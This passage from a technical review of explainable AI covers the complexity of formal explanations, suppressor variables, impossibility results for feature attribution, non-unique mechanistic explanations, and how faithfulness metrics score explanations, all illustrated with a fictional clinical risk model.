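| For one decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| For all decisions | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The global version is easier for diagrams and networks because, as Bassan and colleagues prove, exactly one global sufficient reason is minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons (the patient above has two). Linear models lose their advantage here because a weight shows a feature's contribution to one patient's decision, while a global reason has to hold for every possible patient.

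However, a global sufficient reason has to include every feature that ever affects a decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this may be nearly all the features, so a reader learns little from it. They therefore study reasons that hold with a probability of at least δ. In the global version, that probability is the chance that a randomly picked patient gets the same decision as a second random patient who matches the first on the features in the reason.

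Suppose all eight combinations of findings are equally common, and we match patients on lactate alone. Two patients with high lactate are always both high risk, and two with normal lactate have the same risk level half the time. The average agreement is 0.75, and matching on blood pressure alone gives the same average. At δ = 0.75, lactate and blood pressure are therefore each a minimal global reason, so the minimal reason is no longer unique.

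The global version can nonetheless be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks, provided that the probabilities come from a fixed set of patient records. A computer can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, because on average extra information never lowers the probability. For a single patient, though, extra information can lower it. If a patient's only finding is low blood pressure, the probability of "high risk" is 75% (6/8) when we know nothing about them, but it falls to 50% once we learn that their lactate is normal. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, and finding a minimal reason for one decision is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

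### Realistic patients, voting models and lists of rules

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose no real patient is confused without also having high lactate or low blood pressure. If we ignore that combination, confusion alone guarantees "high risk", which brings the number of smallest sufficient reasons to three, although the model has not changed.

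Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a second model that detects unrealistic inputs, so that explanations can ignore them. They prove that explaining the first model is then at least as hard as explaining the detector. For example, finding the smallest change to an input that alters a decision tree's prediction takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the detector is a neural network. Recognising a realistic X-ray may well require a neural network, even when the diagnostic model is simple.

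Combining models also makes explanation harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on each decision. Finding the minimum change is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees, even if every tree is tiny, but this and most of the other questions take polynomial time if the number of trees is small and fixed. For linear models, finding the minimum change is NP-complete with only two models. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier for a computer to explain than many shallow ones.

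The way a model arranges its rules also affects how much computation an explanation takes. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares decision trees with decision sets and decision lists, the two kinds of if-then rules that students used in the study by Lakkaraju and co-workers. Finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision takes polynomial time for a tree, but it is NP-hard for sets and lists, even if no rule has more than three conditions. In a tree, a computer can check each end point and count the changes needed to reach it. In a set of rules, reversing a decision may mean avoiding every rule at once, and a change that avoids one rule can trigger another.

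Ordyniak and colleagues also examine what makes these problems hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k is some other quantity, such as the number of trees. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but only polynomially with n. If k is 5 and n is 1,000, a method that takes 2ᵏ · n steps needs 32,000, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10¹⁵. For ensembles of trees, finding any of the kinds of explanation they study is fixed-parameter tractable when k covers both the number and size of the trees.

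### Counting the parts of a model

A simpler way to define interpretability without a user is to count a model's parts, such as the leaves of a tree or the non-zero coefficients of a linear model. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) point out that these counts can only compare models of the same type, since leaves and coefficients are different units. They propose "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a tree this is the number of nodes, for a linear model the number of features (plus any constant term), and for a neural network the number of connections. For a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with all past ones, it is the number of past cases.

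The fictional model's high-risk decision shows how much the count depends on the model's form. A tree can test lactate and then, if lactate is normal, blood pressure. It has two tests and three end points, so its decision complexity is 5. A linear model makes the same decisions if it gives one point each for lactate and blood pressure and none for confusion. Its complexity is 3, or 4 with a constant term. A nearest-neighbour model built on 10,000 patients has a complexity of 10,000, although a doctor may find "this patient resembles these five" easy to follow.

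The count for trees also seems too high. A balanced tree with 64 end points has 127 nodes, but a prediction for one patient uses only six tests. Decision complexity therefore measures the effort of reading the whole tree rather than following one decision, even though Jo and colleagues say they mainly care about how a person can walk through a model's decisions.

They use the measure to examine how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. On standard fairness datasets, with the same limit on disparities between groups, the best complex models were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their trees.

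### Interpretability as a constraint on training

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why requiring interpretability lowers accuracy in some studies and not in others. They leave "interpretable" undefined and assume only that someone has sorted the possible models into interpretable and not interpretable. Training is then restricted to the interpretable ones. The resulting model's error is the error of the best interpretable model plus the extra error from failing to find that model with limited data.

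Restricting the set of allowed models can't lower the error of the best model in the set. But it often reduces the extra error that comes from learning from limited data, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidental patterns. Suppose the best possible network is wrong for 8% of patients and the best small tree for 10%. With few training records, the extra error might be 6 points for the network and 2 for the tree, so the tree has the lower total error, 12% against 14%. With many records, the extra error might shrink to 1 point for the network and 0.5 for the tree, so the network has the lower total, 9% against 10.5%.

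This analysis holds for any definition of interpretability that sorts models in this way, including definitions that depend on the user. Dziugaite and colleagues allow such definitions, and in one of their examples an image classifier counts as interpretable only if its highlighted regions seem sensible to human annotators.

### Hard for a computer, hard for a person

The main objection to complexity-based definitions is that a task can be hard for an algorithm without being hard for a person. The students in Lakkaraju and co-workers' study did much better with decision sets than with decision lists, but the complexity results for the two are the same. The students were applying rules rather than searching for the smallest change, and this mismatch is part of the problem because the definition measures the difficulty of a task that people may never attempt.

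The complexity class of a question can also change without any difference that a doctor would notice. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied models that add up a separate effect for each feature, much like Caruana and co-workers' pneumonia model. If small neural networks or groups of trees calculate the effects, finding the minimum change takes polynomial time when each feature has a few fixed values, such as age bands, but is NP-complete when features can take any value in a range. In both cases, a doctor could read a graph of each effect.

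An easy class also does not guarantee that a person can understand the model. A decision tree with a million nodes belongs to the same class as one with five, but its smallest sufficient reason might contain 200 features.

The defence of this definition is that an explanation is useless if nobody can compute it. Ordyniak and colleagues argue that complexity determines which kinds of explanation can work for large systems. A doctor given a list of a network's weights would have to do the same search as a computer, but more slowly. Studies cited by Bassan, Huang and Katz also give the definition some indirect support. In these studies, sufficient reasons and minimal changes helped people predict a model's output better than attribution scores did.

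The defence is strongest for large models and explanations that come with a guarantee. For a record of thirty yes-or-no findings, a computer can try every change of up to three findings by running the model 4,525 times, whatever the model's class. An X-ray has far too many pixels for this. But the doctor may not need the *smallest* sufficient reason. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, although a smaller one may exist. This shortcut is not enough for a neural network, because even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete.

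Barceló and colleagues, who do not present their definition as the right one, acknowledge that it considers only the worst case and depends on which questions one asks, and that most other definitions refer to people. Their definition still depends on the user indirectly, because different users ask different questions. A doctor who wants to know what would make a patient low risk needs the minimum change, while a hospital that wants to know which findings the model ever uses needs the global sufficient reason. Decision trees and linear models are equally good for the doctor's question, but trees are better for the hospital's.

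## What would make an explanation formally correct?

An explanation of even a simple model can be wrong, but we need a standard for a correct explanation before we can call it wrong. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that most explanation methods have no such standard because their developers start with an algorithm instead of a problem. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar inputs. The paper that introduced LIME never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so whatever LIME highlights is important by definition.

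That paper describes a hypothetical model that predicts flu. LIME highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor then decides whether to trust the prediction. This works only if the highlighted features have something to do with flu, and nothing in the algorithm guarantees that they do.

### The statistical association property

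Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a requirement, the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome:

e(j) marks feature x(j) as important ⇒ x(j) and y are not independent,

where e(j) is the feature's attribution and y is the true outcome, not the model's output. Checking this takes patient records with known outcomes, but no expert annotation.

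Suppressor variables are the main reason that methods fail. A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In a clinical case from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose a typical reading is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 75. A reading of 150 is 30 above normal for the younger patient but 10 above normal for the older one. A good model corrects for this, so being young raises the predicted risk at any given reading. A doctor who sees "age 30" listed as a reason might wrongly conclude that young people get the disease more often, or that the model is broken.

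A two-feature example makes the effect exact. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature X₁ is Y plus noise with a variance of 0.8. Feature X₂ is pure noise with a variance of 0.5, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. On its own, X₂ predicts Y no better than a coin toss, but it reveals much of the noise in X₁. The best estimate of that noise is

0.8 × (√0.8 / √0.5) × X₂ ≈ 1.01 X₂,

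so the best linear model subtracts it and uses X₁ − 1.01 X₂. Scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. The model is right 97% of the time, compared with 87% for X₁ alone. The irrelevant feature has the slightly larger weight.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what common explainable AI (XAI) methods output for this type of problem. The table applies several of these methods to the numbers above. Where the result depends on the patient, the table uses X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = −0.5.

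| Method | What it reports | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how fast the output changes with the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | the feature's share of this prediction | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Permutation importance | the rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Counterfactual | the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.50 | +0.50 |
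| Pattern | the feature's covariance with the model's output | positive | 0 |

LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and layer-wise relevance propagation also give X₂ credit. So does pixel flipping, a perturbation test that many researchers use to score other methods. Pattern and two other methods that account for how the features vary together in the training data give it none. Whether Shapley values give X₂ credit depends on what they divide up. If they divide the full model's R², the share of variation the model explains, X₂ gets zero.

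A linear model with two weights is about as readable as a model can be, but treating its weights as measures of feature importance is still the same mistake. Haufe and colleagues therefore extend the criticism to models built to be interpretable.

### Two meanings of importance

A good reply is that the model does use X₂. If a hospital stopped recording it, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%, so an explanation of the *model* that left X₂ out would be unfaithful.

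In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two meanings of importance behind this dispute. Both features are important if importance means influence on the model's decision, but only X₁ is important if it means a statistical relation to the outcome. They accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model helps with debugging, but argue that people usually take an explanation to be about the outcome.

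| Feature | Does changing it alter the output? | Is it associated with the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | yes | yes |
| Age, as a correction for blood pressure | yes | no |
| Laterality marker in the COVID-19 detectors | yes | yes, in the training data |
| A duplicate blood-pressure reading that the model ignores | no | yes |

A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs the middle column, and a researcher looking for causes of disease needs the last column as a starting point. A doctor needs both to judge whether a model is sound. Reporting that age alters the blood-pressure model's output but is not by itself related to the disease would prevent both misreadings.

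The third row shows that the property does not detect shortcuts. The markers were associated with COVID-19 in the training data, so a method that highlights them passes. At a hospital that uses one style of marker for everyone, the same heatmap would fail, so the result depends on the population as well as the explanation.

A program could also easily satisfy the property without explaining the model, by testing each feature's association with the outcome and never running the model. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) avoid this by relating features to a local approximation of the model's output. They write that using the true outcome "would explain the task, not the model".

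### Features that matter only together

The property tests one feature at a time, so it can rule out features that matter in combination. Suppose the fictional deterioration model's risks are accurate, and nobody on one ward has low blood pressure. Of 20 patients who are not confused, 10 have high lactate, so their average risk is (10 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.40. Of 11 confused patients, 2 have high lactate, so their average risk is (2 × 0.85 + 9 × 0.30) / 11 = 0.40. Confusion therefore has no association with deterioration on this ward, and the property rules out marking it as important, even though confusion raises every patient's risk whatever their lactate.

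Wilming and colleagues consider such exact cancellation irrelevant in practice, and it is contrived. Interactions are harder to dismiss. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one signal mixed with noise, and a third contains only the noise. None of the three is associated with the outcome by itself, so under a strict reading of the property, an explanation should highlight none of them. Gjølbye and colleagues' method credits the first two features and gives the noise feature zero, which is sensible but technically violates the property.

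In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that testing features one at a time is not enough, and add causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 130 after 20 grams points to diabetes, since the expected reading is 133 with the disease and 93 without it. After 100 grams, the expected readings are 165 and 125, so the same result points to a healthy patient. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

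Their version measures what carbohydrate would reveal about diabetes if someone had *set* the glucose level rather than observed it. The disease would then no longer affect the glucose level, so carbohydrate would reveal nothing about it and gets a value of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from data alone. In medicine, this approach therefore needs experts to identify the causes instead of annotating explanations.

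### Tests with a known answer

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features carry information about the outcome and can score explanations without an annotator. For their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues made 8-by-8-pixel images. A signal that differed between two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was a suppressor, useful only for removing the distractor from the upper left.

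They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the others, with random guessing scoring 0.5. With a strong signal, Pattern scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Permutation importance even scored the corner with only the distractor higher than the corner with only the signal.

These scores depend on the answer key, which counts a pixel as correct if it is related to the class. LIME scores lower for highlighting a suppressor pixel, even though the classifier uses that pixel. The benchmark measures how well a method finds features related to the outcome, but does not test whether an explanation should do this.

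Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a different design in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark over part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. Networks trained in the first condition scored 0.92, but their score fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that they had learned to rely on it. The watermark should be the most important feature for these networks, whether importance means influence on the model or association with the outcome.

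The training condition barely affected the results of the five attribution methods they tested. It explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark area, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no model. In the X-ray studies discussed earlier, a heatmap might also highlight laterality markers and metal tokens whatever the network had learned, because they too are conspicuous objects with sharp edges. DeGrave and colleagues' experiment of swapping the markers is therefore firmer evidence about the COVID-19 detectors than the heatmaps are.

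Synthetic tests can prove that a method fails, but not that it will work on real patients. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and recommend simulations designed for each field. Some tests are more realistic because they add artificial lesions to real brain scans. Researchers know where they put each lesion, but not whether real disease changes a scan in the same way. Real suppressors are also rarely completely unrelated to the disease being predicted. Age, for example, is at least weakly associated with many diseases, and the property allows an attribution of any size for a feature with any association. Wilming, Kieslich and their co-authors concede that the correct size is unclear in such cases.

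### What attributions cannot reveal

Another approach is to list axioms, rules that any good attribution should obey. One axiom, from Sundararajan and co-workers (2017), says that if an input differs from a reference input in a single feature and the model gives different outputs for the two, that feature must receive some importance. Haufe and colleagues call such axioms useful sanity checks but say they do not define correctness.

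In the two-feature example, this axiom contradicts the statistical association property. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in X₂, and the model's outputs for them differ, so the axiom requires credit for X₂ while the property forbids it. No attribution method can satisfy both, so a method's designer has to decide first whether the explanation is about the model or the outcome.

Choosing the model does not solve everything. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine two axioms that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy:

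- Completeness: the attributions sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a set of reference cases, as the fictional patient's Shapley values did.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from the dose of a drug alone. It predicts 0.50 for this patient and averages 0.30 over the reference cases, so completeness requires the dose's attribution to be 0.20. The attribution would be 0.20 whether the predicted risk rises or falls as the dose increases from its current level. Linearity extends this problem to models with many features.

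Now suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling model and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is what a user could achieve by guessing. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include simple bent lines, as neural networks are, and reference cases that are not all close to the patient. It does not apply to linear models. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer.

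Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on standard datasets, since a worst-case guarantee might matter little if real networks avoided the worst case. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

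This matters for medical uses of attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and co-workers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not safe in general. The proposed remedy is to define the question precisely and run the model on the relevant inputs. The counterfactual for the fictional alarm came from such runs.

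*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid this limit. In the fictional model, the two overlapping findings, lactate and low blood pressure, might get one joint score.

### One network, many mechanisms

Attributions describe how inputs relate to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm inside a network and the neurons that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is only one correct answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

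One of the researchers' networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. This made 45,543 interpretations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

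They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the network. They tested each possible match with an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. If the algorithm describes the network, the same swap should change the algorithm's output and the network's output in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

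The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, so the problem may be less severe in large models trained on many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues note that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. They also consider the practical reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for an engineer adjusting a network, but not for a hospital that wants to know which of two lines of reasoning its model follows.

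*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind the interchange test. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's steps so that interventions have matching effects. The paper proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. It shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

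In practice, mappings could often be learned even where the theorem does not apply. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. When the mapping was complex, language models with random, untrained weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of interventions. These models could not do the task, so the match came from the mapping. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability has the same weakness if it allows any translation and any mental model.

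Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues studied, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only after full training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts nonlinearly. A linear test could therefore reject a correct explanation, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

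## How is an explanation's faithfulness to the model scored?

Proving that an explanation matches a network's inner workings is hard, so most faithfulness scores use only inputs and outputs. A perturbation test removes or changes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. It needs the model and some data, but no expert annotation.

The score depends on what we take the explanation to mean. If a program gives "high lactate" as the reason for a patient's risk, it might mean that the risk would be lower without the high lactate, or that high lactate is enough by itself for a high risk. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the metrics all compare an explanation with the model's behaviour but test different interpretations of the explanation. They prove that any two of infidelity,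 comprehensiveness and sufficiency, all defined below, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

In the formulas, s(x) is the model's score for input x. For the fictional patient with high lactate (L), low blood pressure (B) and confusion (A), the score is the predicted risk, 0.90. For a classifier, the score is the probability of the class predicted for the original input, and that class stays the same throughout the test.

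### Scoring a selected rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on R, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency tests whether R alone is enough to produce the prediction, so a lower score is better. In the fictional model, removing a finding means marking it as absent.

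| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| L, B | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| L, A | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B, A | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Lactate is a better rationale than confusion by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness, because low blood pressure can substitute for lactate when we remove it. The two measures also conflict when a rationale contains two findings, since lactate and blood pressure together have the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency.

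A rationale that includes all three findings scores 0 and 0.80, the best values in this model, although the doctor learns nothing from it. The scores can therefore be compared fairly only between rationales of similar length. To score a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by taking the top-ranked words. They either take as many words as human annotators marked on average, which requires some annotation, or average the scores of the rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

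They also report scores for randomly chosen words, because the size of a drop in confidence depends on the model. In one task, the model read reports of clinical trials and inferred whether a treatment had changed an outcome. Attention weights matched the evidence marked by people far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the most attention barely changed the model's confidence (a comprehensiveness of −0.002, against −0.001 for random words). That model was not very accurate, and weak models tend to show small differences. On film reviews, where the model was right 97% of the time, attention again agreed best with people, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, and 0.058 for random words).

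### Scoring an order of importance

Instead of choosing one cut-off, a test can remove features one after another, starting with the most important. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, average the drops along the way to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to K,

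where xₖ is the input after k removals. Higher is better, and the claim is that removing features in this order quickly destroys the prediction.

Samek and colleagues replaced small squares of an image with random values, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on all three of their datasets. On photographs unlike the network's training images, heatmaps based on gradients scored below a random ordering of the squares. In a separate experiment, AOPC and a network's accuracy rose together during training, so a high AOPC may reflect a good network as well as a good heatmap.

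The deletion score in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) is nearly the same test as AOPC. It plots the remaining probability against the fraction of the input removed and takes the area under the curve, so lower is better. With the same steps, weights and replacement values, it ranks explanations exactly as AOPC does. The paper's insertion score starts from a blurred image, restores the most important pixels first and also takes the area under the curve, but higher is better. It tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to bring the prediction back.

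The table scores three orders of the fictional patient's findings. Shapley values give the order L, B, A. Ranking the findings by how much the risk drops when each is removed alone puts A first, with L and B tied. Adding the findings to an empty record raises the risk fastest in the order L, A, B.

| Order | AOPC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
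| L, B, A | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| A, L, B | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| L, A, B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For example, deleting L, B and A in turn takes the risk from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of (0.45 + 0.85 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.55. The best order for insertion is the worst of the three for deletion, because the risk recovers quickly when findings that complement each other are inserted early, but falls quickly only when both substitutes are removed early.

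The stopping point also affects which order scores higher. After one removal, AOPC is 0.09 for the order that starts with confusion and 0.025 for the Shapley order, but by the end of the curve the Shapley order is ahead. Stopping at 15.7% of an image therefore saves computing time but can also change which order ranks first.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also observes that sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses insertion to score the faithfulness of heatmaps on eight datasets, including CT images of lung nodules and pancreatic tumours. On these scans, a good insertion score means the highlighted area is enough for the network to reach its diagnosis, but the network might reach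 the same diagnosis without it.

*OpenXAI* (2022) introduced two gap scores, which change features at random instead of removing them:

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)| when x′ changes the k most important features

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)| when x′ changes all the other features

A faithful explanation should have a high prediction gap on important features (PGI), because changing those features should change the prediction, and a low prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). For continuous features such as blood pressure, the change is random noise. The final score combines the results for different values of k.

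For the fictional patient, we can redraw each changed finding so that it is present half the time. If lactate is the top feature, PGI is 0.025 and PGU is 0.108. If confusion is the top feature, PGI is 0.090 and PGU is 0.175. Confusion is again better on one score, PGI, and lactate is better on the other, PGU. The vertical bars ignore the direction of the change, which matters when a feature lowers the patient's risk. Removing such a feature raises the risk, which improves the explanation's PGI but worsens its comprehensiveness.

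### Scoring the numbers themselves

All the scores so far use an attribution only to select or rank features. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests whether the numbers predict how far the output moves:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is the change subtracted from the input, φ is the list of attributions, and φ · I is the drop they predict. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. When we remove lactate from the fictional record, its Shapley value predicts a drop of 0.320, but the actual drop is 0.05, so the squared error is 0.073. The next table compares the Shapley values (0.320, 0.295 and 0.185) with the drops from removing each finding alone (0.05, 0.05 and 0.18).

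| Findings removed at a time | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the single-removal drops |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.044 | 0 |
| two | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| all three | 0 | 0.270 |

The single-removal drops are perfect in the top row by construction. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if the test removes one feature at a time, the best explanation is the set of single-removal drops, which researchers call occlusion. If the test makes tiny changes instead, the best explanation is the gradient. Shapley values are best under a particular mix of removals. For three findings, this mix gives equal weight to the six ways of removing one or two findings, and the attributions must add up to the full 0.80.

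This result is useful for designing explanations, because a developer can choose the changes that matter and derive the best attribution for them. Infidelity is less useful for comparing existing methods, because the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), makes a weaker demand:

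faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φ(i) over i in S, s(x) − s(x without S)),

where S ranges over sets of features of one fixed size. Higher is better. The claim is that sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops, so doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged. For the exact Shapley values of the fictional patient, the numbers are:

| Removed | Total attribution | Actual drop |
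|---|---|---|
| L | 0.320 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.295 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.185 | 0.18 |
| L, B | 0.615 | 0.60 |
| L, A | 0.505 | 0.25 |
| B, A | 0.480 | 0.20 |

The correlation is about −0.98 when we remove one finding at a time and about +1.00 when we remove two. For the single-removal drops, the signs are reversed, at +1.00 and −0.99. A researcher who tried only one removal size could conclude that either method was almost perfect or almost as bad as possible, though neither set of attributions contains a mistake. The scores change because the effect of lactate and blood pressure shows only when we remove both.

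Correlations based on three points can easily be extreme, and larger inputs may give better results. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) scored 13 explanation methods on models that read scanned documents. The methods ranked very similarly whether the test removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the input. But all three levels remove many features at once, so the result does not show whether rankings stay similar between removing one feature and removing several. Large inputs also have too many sets of features to try them all. Thirty findings, for example, contain 142,506 sets of five, so software tests a sample and the score is an estimate.

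### What replaces a removed value?

Most models need a value in every field, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing it. Suppose a version of the fictional model takes lactate as a number or as "not measured". The patient's lactate is 4.0 and the predicted risk is 0.90. Three reasonable replacements might give these results:

| Replacement | New risk | Drop | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
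| the hospital's median, 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | the effect of a high result compared with a typical one |
| the patient's nearest earlier value, 3.6 | 0.89 | 0.01 | the effect of the rise since that test |
| deletion ("not measured") | 0.78 | 0.12 | the effect of the result and of having the test at all |

Deletion causes the largest drop because a missing test is informative. Doctors often order a lactate test because they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn that an unmeasured lactate is a good sign. Deleting the value makes this patient resemble one whose doctors weren't worried. An evaluator can isolate the effect of the test result by keeping the record that the test was done and replacing only the number.

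If doctors test mainly patients who look ill, the median of the recorded values will be higher than the median for all the hospital's patients. The earlier value is realistic for this patient, but it makes a persistently abnormal result look unimportant. If a patient's lactate has been 4.0 all day, replacing the latest result with the earlier one would give a drop of zero.

The same question arises with other kinds of data. *TimeREISE* (2022), which explains predictions from time series, starts its insertion test from a signal made up only of mean values. For a heart tracing, that signal would be a flat line, which a model could treat as a stopped heart rather than as missing information.

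Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the choice. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Because the notice explains why an applicant fell short, they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the standard for approval rather than someone who qualified easily. By the same reasoning, the replacement values used to explain why an alarm sounded could come from patients just below the alarm threshold. The evaluator would have to report that choice along with the score.

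### Inputs unlike any real case

A replacement value can be normal by itself and still make the record implausible. Suppose a record contains a systolic pressure of 80 and a mean pressure of 55. If we raise the systolic value to a typical 120 and leave the mean alone, the usual formula implies a diastolic pressure of about 23, which hardly any patient would have. The model was trained on few, if any, such records, so a change in its output may show only that the input is unusual.

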